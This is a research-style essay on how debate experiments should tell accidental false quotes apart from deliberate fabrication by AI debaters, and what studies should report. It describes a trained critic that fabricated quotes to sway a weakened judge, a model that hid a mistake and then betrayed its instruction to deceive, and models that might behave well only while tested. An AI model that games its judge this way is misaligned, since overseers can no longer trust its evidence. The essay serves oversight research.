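Sometimes the judge makes things up. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes a debate about a programming solution that passed all ten of its tests. Both debaters explained correctly how the code worked, but the judge ruled the solution incorrect. It claimed that the program would overwrite the last item in a list, although the line above the one it cited prevents this. It then wrote out two traces of the program's output, which contradicted each other and were both wrong. The paper suggests that the judge's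 prompt contributed by asking it to construct its own counterexample. Anyone who looked only at the verdict might have blamed a dishonest debater.

Concessions distort the win rate in the other direction. If the debater in the dishonest role conceded every debate, the judge would be right every time without having resisted any lies. For this reason, Khan and colleagues warn against tuning debaters for judge accuracy and recommend tuning them to win from both sides. The effect can be hard to notice. When they reworded a small part of their consultant prompt, concessions affected an extra 3% of the questions.

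### Splitting up a win rate

Suppose dishonest-role debaters win 20 of 100 debates. The experimenters remove that side's false quotes from the transcripts, have the same judge decide the debates again, and find that the dishonest role now wins 15. To keep the example simple, assume that those 15 were all among the original 20, so five verdicts changed. The experimenters then test whether the debaters knew that the quotes in those five debates were false, and find support for intent in two. (All of these numbers are invented.)

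| Wins for the dishonest role | Number | What they are evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| The debater still wins without its false quotes | 15 | Misleading use of real quotes, false claims outside quotes, weak opponents or judge error |
| The debater wins only with its false quotes, and tests support intent | 2 | Knowing fabrication that changed the verdict |
| The debater wins only with its false quotes, and tests don't support intent | 3 | False evidence that changed the verdict for an unknown or innocent reason |

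The tests support a rate of 2% for knowing fabrication that changed the verdict, or up to 5% if the three remaining cases are undecided rather than shown to be errors. Treating the win rate as a deception rate would give 20%. The 2% is very uncertain because it comes from only 100 debates, with a 95% interval from about 0.2% to 7%.

Some of the 15 wins that remain after the removal of false quotes still involved deception. A debater that attributes a real line to the wrong character misleads the judge, but the line stays in because the quote itself is real. The decomposition covers only false quotes, so experimenters would have to repeat it for misstated sources.

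If the experimenters removed a false quote, they would also need to remove any objection from the opponent that the quote wasn't in the story, since it would refer to something that no longer appears. Khan and colleagues found that model judges favour longer arguments, so shortening one side's argument could also make that side lose, regardless of what was cut. As a control, the experimenters could delete real but unimportant text of the same length. If that also turned two of the 20 wins into losses, we should be much less sure that the false quotes explain all five changes.

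A real judge would probably change some verdicts in both directions. If seven of the 20 wins became losses and two losses became wins, the total would still fall to 15, but false quotes would have contributed to seven of the original wins instead of five. Experimenters should compare the verdicts debate by debate. They should also have the judge decide each version several times, since some verdicts would change on a second reading of the same transcript.

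Another method is to have the debater rewrite its argument while a program rejects any false quotes. This shows what the debater loses when it can't use false quotes at all, instead of whether the verdict depended on a quote, which is what deletion shows. If the dishonest role won 18 debates after rewriting, it would have found other ways to win three of the five. Banning false quotes would then help the judge less than the original decomposition suggests.

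### Mistaking errors for lies, and lies for errors

Counting every false quote as a lie makes debate look better tested than it is. Suppose the dishonest role used a false quote in 30 of the 100 debates, including the five in which it changed the verdict. If all 30 are counted as lies, 25 of them, or 83%, made no difference. But suppose the tests support intent in only eight of the 30, including two that changed the verdict. Then six of those eight, or 75%, made no difference. The two rates are similar, but with only eight cases, the 95% interval for the second runs from 35% to 97%.

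The other 22 false quotes may be a poor guide to how a debater would lie on purpose. A debater that lies on purpose would pick claims that its opponent can't easily disprove, while one that garbles a passage by accident doesn't choose its errors to be hard to expose.

Khan and colleagues say it is unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models. Their own models had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which they say makes models tend toward honesty, and the debaters' habit of conceding is consistent with that. The accuracies of 76% for model judges and 88% for human judges therefore come from debates in which fairly honest models had to defend a wrong answer. Judges could be considerably less accurate against models that lie readily.

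Telling a model to deceive does not guarantee that a debate experiment tests deception. In one experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the prompt told the model solving a maths problem to hide a subtle mistake and reach a wrong answer. Early in training, the model sometimes gave itself away, in one case by writing, "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training continued, it ignored the instruction and solved the problems normally, probably because correct solutions were the easier way to win. A model that stops deceiving once honesty is more likely to win is an easy opponent. The paper calls prompted misalignment a relatively mild test and leaves learned misalignment to future work.

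The same paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, also gives a reason not to dismiss false quotes as glitches. The researchers trained a critic to argue that another model's solutions were wrong. Both roles used a single model from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash class, and the judge was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. With the ordinary judge, the critic learned to point out steps the solution had skipped and to quibble over the wording of problems. The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its written reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. Against this judge, the critic "routinely fabricates direct quotes" or falsely claims that the solver misread the problem, often in bold or capital letters, and the judge is easily swayed.

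Unlike the judge in a story debate, this judge could see both the problem and the solution. The critic seems likely to have invented quotes from those texts, in which case the judge could have caught it by checking them. The critic's behaviour also depended on which judge it faced, as we would expect if training rewards whatever works on the judge. This behaviour resembles the spurious critiques that another team's debaters learned in training on competition mathematics.

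The researchers describe the fabrication from reading transcripts and give no rate, so we don't know how common it was before training or how much it increased. They also don't test whether the critic internally represented the quotes as false. Still, an experimenter who labeled the first few invented quotes as hallucinations could have missed a tactic that was winning debates.

A critic may develop such tactics regardless of its prompt. In the experiments with the ordinary judge, the researchers by default instructed the critic to put the truth first and to confirm correct solutions. In another version, they asked it for the strongest evidence against the solution. After training, they saw the same adversarial quibbling with both prompts.

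### Whether intent matters

One could reply that it doesn't matter to the judge whether the debater lied or misread the page, since a wrong answer based on a nonexistent quote is wrong either way. A remark in *Debating for Better Reasoning* (2025) supports this view. In its debates, the debaters can see an image but the judge can't. The paper lists two dangers together: a debater can follow all the rules and still deceive, and an eloquent debater that hallucinates what is in the image can lead the judge to a false conclusion.

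This view is right for judging a single verdict, because someone who relied on the wrong answer gains nothing from learning that the debater meant well. It is also a good reason to report how often false quotes change verdicts, even if no one has settled what the debaters knew.

But researchers usually run these experiments to decide what to do next, and that decision depends heavily on why the quotes were false. For example, they could give the debater a tool that lets it quote only by line number, with software pasting in the text. If the false quotes were copying errors, this would nearly eliminate the problem. If the debater was inventing quotes because they won debates, it would probably start misusing real ones, and the experimenters would need an opponent or a judge that could catch the misuse.

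Whether adding judges helps also depends on the cause. Khan and colleagues found that taking the majority of three GPT-4-Turbo verdicts reduced errors in debate by 19%. Voting helps when a judge's mistakes vary from one reading to the next, so it helps much less if training has taught the debater a falsehood that this judge reliably believes. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites theoretical concerns that systematic judge errors could let dishonest debaters win, a risk that a diverse jury may reduce.

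Confabulation and strategic fabrication also lead to different forecasts. Suppose 2% of a debater's quotes are false. If these are random errors, we can expect about 200 in the next 10,000 quotes, spread across important and unimportant questions. A strategic debater with the same rate might put nearly all of its false quotes where they would change the outcome. Its rate could also jump if somebody removed a check or trained it against a more gullible judge.

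The difference between strategic fabrication and confabulation matters for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* considers a system that does alignment research inside an AI company. It treats this as a low-stakes setting, where a small number of mistakes is acceptable and training can continue while the system is in use. Scattered quoting errors could be acceptable there. But the sketch also assumes a solution to exploration hacking, in which debaters fail to explore certain strategies during training. If a debater never tried fabrication while the experimenters were watching, a low rate of false quotes in training would be weak evidence of what it could do later.

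Many of these decisions depend more on whether incentives affect false quoting than on whether the model knows the quotes are false. The critic that fabricated quotes would be a problem for its trainers even if it had no representation of which quotes were false. Knowledge matters more for other questions, such as whether asking the model about a quote would reveal a fabrication, or whether the model could recognise a test and behave well until it was over. A study that shows how rewards affect false quoting can therefore be useful even if it can't establish what the model knows.

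### What a study should report

Readers can separate these explanations only if experimenters publish more than the judge's accuracy. Most of the following items require more work on the existing transcripts but no new debates.

- The number of quotes and the share that are false in each role, by type of fault. The figures should include untagged quotes and a sample of verified ones.
- How often each side conceded, and the win rate with and without those debates.
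- The judge's accuracy before it reads any debate, its full prompt, and its verdicts with the answers in both orders. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* also measures what judges believed beforehand, since otherwise debate could get credit for an opinion that the judge already held.
- How the judge's verdicts change when experimenters relabel real quotes as unverified. If they don't change, the judge is ignoring the check.
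- The checker's own error rate, counted separately for each side's claims. In the fictional-worlds debates, this would have revealed much of the problem.
- The number of verdicts that change when experimenters remove false quotes, alongside the number that change when they remove harmless text of the same length.
- For each false quote that changed a verdict, whether the evidence supports knowledge, supports sincere error or leaves the case undecided.
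- Which answer each debater believed before it had a side. Carro and colleagues found that models tended to prefer the position that suited the judge's persona over the one that matched their own earlier answers, so experimenters should ask before describing the judge.
- How the debaters were trained, what their prompts said about honesty, and how many drafts they wrote for each argument. The rejected drafts should be available too.

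An accurate summary of the invented example would be that the dishonest role won 20 of 100 debates, five of those wins depended on false quotes, and there was evidence of knowing fabrication in two of the five. It should also mention that the experiment included only eight known lies and, if true, that the debaters came from models trained towards honesty.
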